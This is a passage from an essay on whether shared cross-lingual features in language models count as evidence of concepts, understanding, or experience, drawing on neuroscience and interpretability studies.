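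These patients have a concept of a dog that doesn't belong to either language. So a model could have one even if it had few features that respond to both "dog" and "perro", or represented pictures and words along different directions, as Lee and colleagues found in CLIP. A missing shared feature is evidence against the invariance claim, but not evidence that the model lacks the concept. Yan notes that the study covers only four people and two related languages. The patients had also heard the two languages side by side for most of their lives, so the study can't show that this arrangement develops without paired data.

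Whether similar statistics are a confound depends on the claim. They don't confound the claim that a feature stands for the same concept in English and Spanish, provided that the model uses the match, because they are a way of learning what the words have in common. They are still a confound for the claim that the feature is about dogs. As Williams points out, internal states may match the world only because they match language, which reflects the world.

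Landau and Keren object similarly to the claim that different models converge on the structure of reality. They argue that measures of alignment show that two systems organize inputs similarly, but don't determine what any internal state represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

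### From a shared feature to a concept

An invariance result is good evidence of a concept, in a modest sense of the word, if the feature is also active on forms that training never linked, stays inactive when the same words have other meanings, and affects the output in the same way in each language. A model with such a feature can recognize one thing in many forms and use that recognition to produce its output. Activity on only a sentence and its translation is much weaker evidence.

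Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, and a single feature could provide only the first, which is connecting different appearances of one thing. The second is knowing facts about that thing and keeping track of changes. A model could have the first without the second if, for example, it recognized the Golden Gate Bridge in forty languages but was wrong about which two places the bridge connects. The third is grasping a principle that unifies many facts.

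We also can't tell from an invariance result whether a model has experiences. Even in people, brain activity related to concepts can occur without awareness. *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks* reports such activity for words that participants weren't aware of seeing. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of research on anesthesia, finds that neurons can keep responding to sensory input after a patient becomes unresponsive. It adds that neither a lack of movement nor a lack of later memories proves that the patient experienced nothing.
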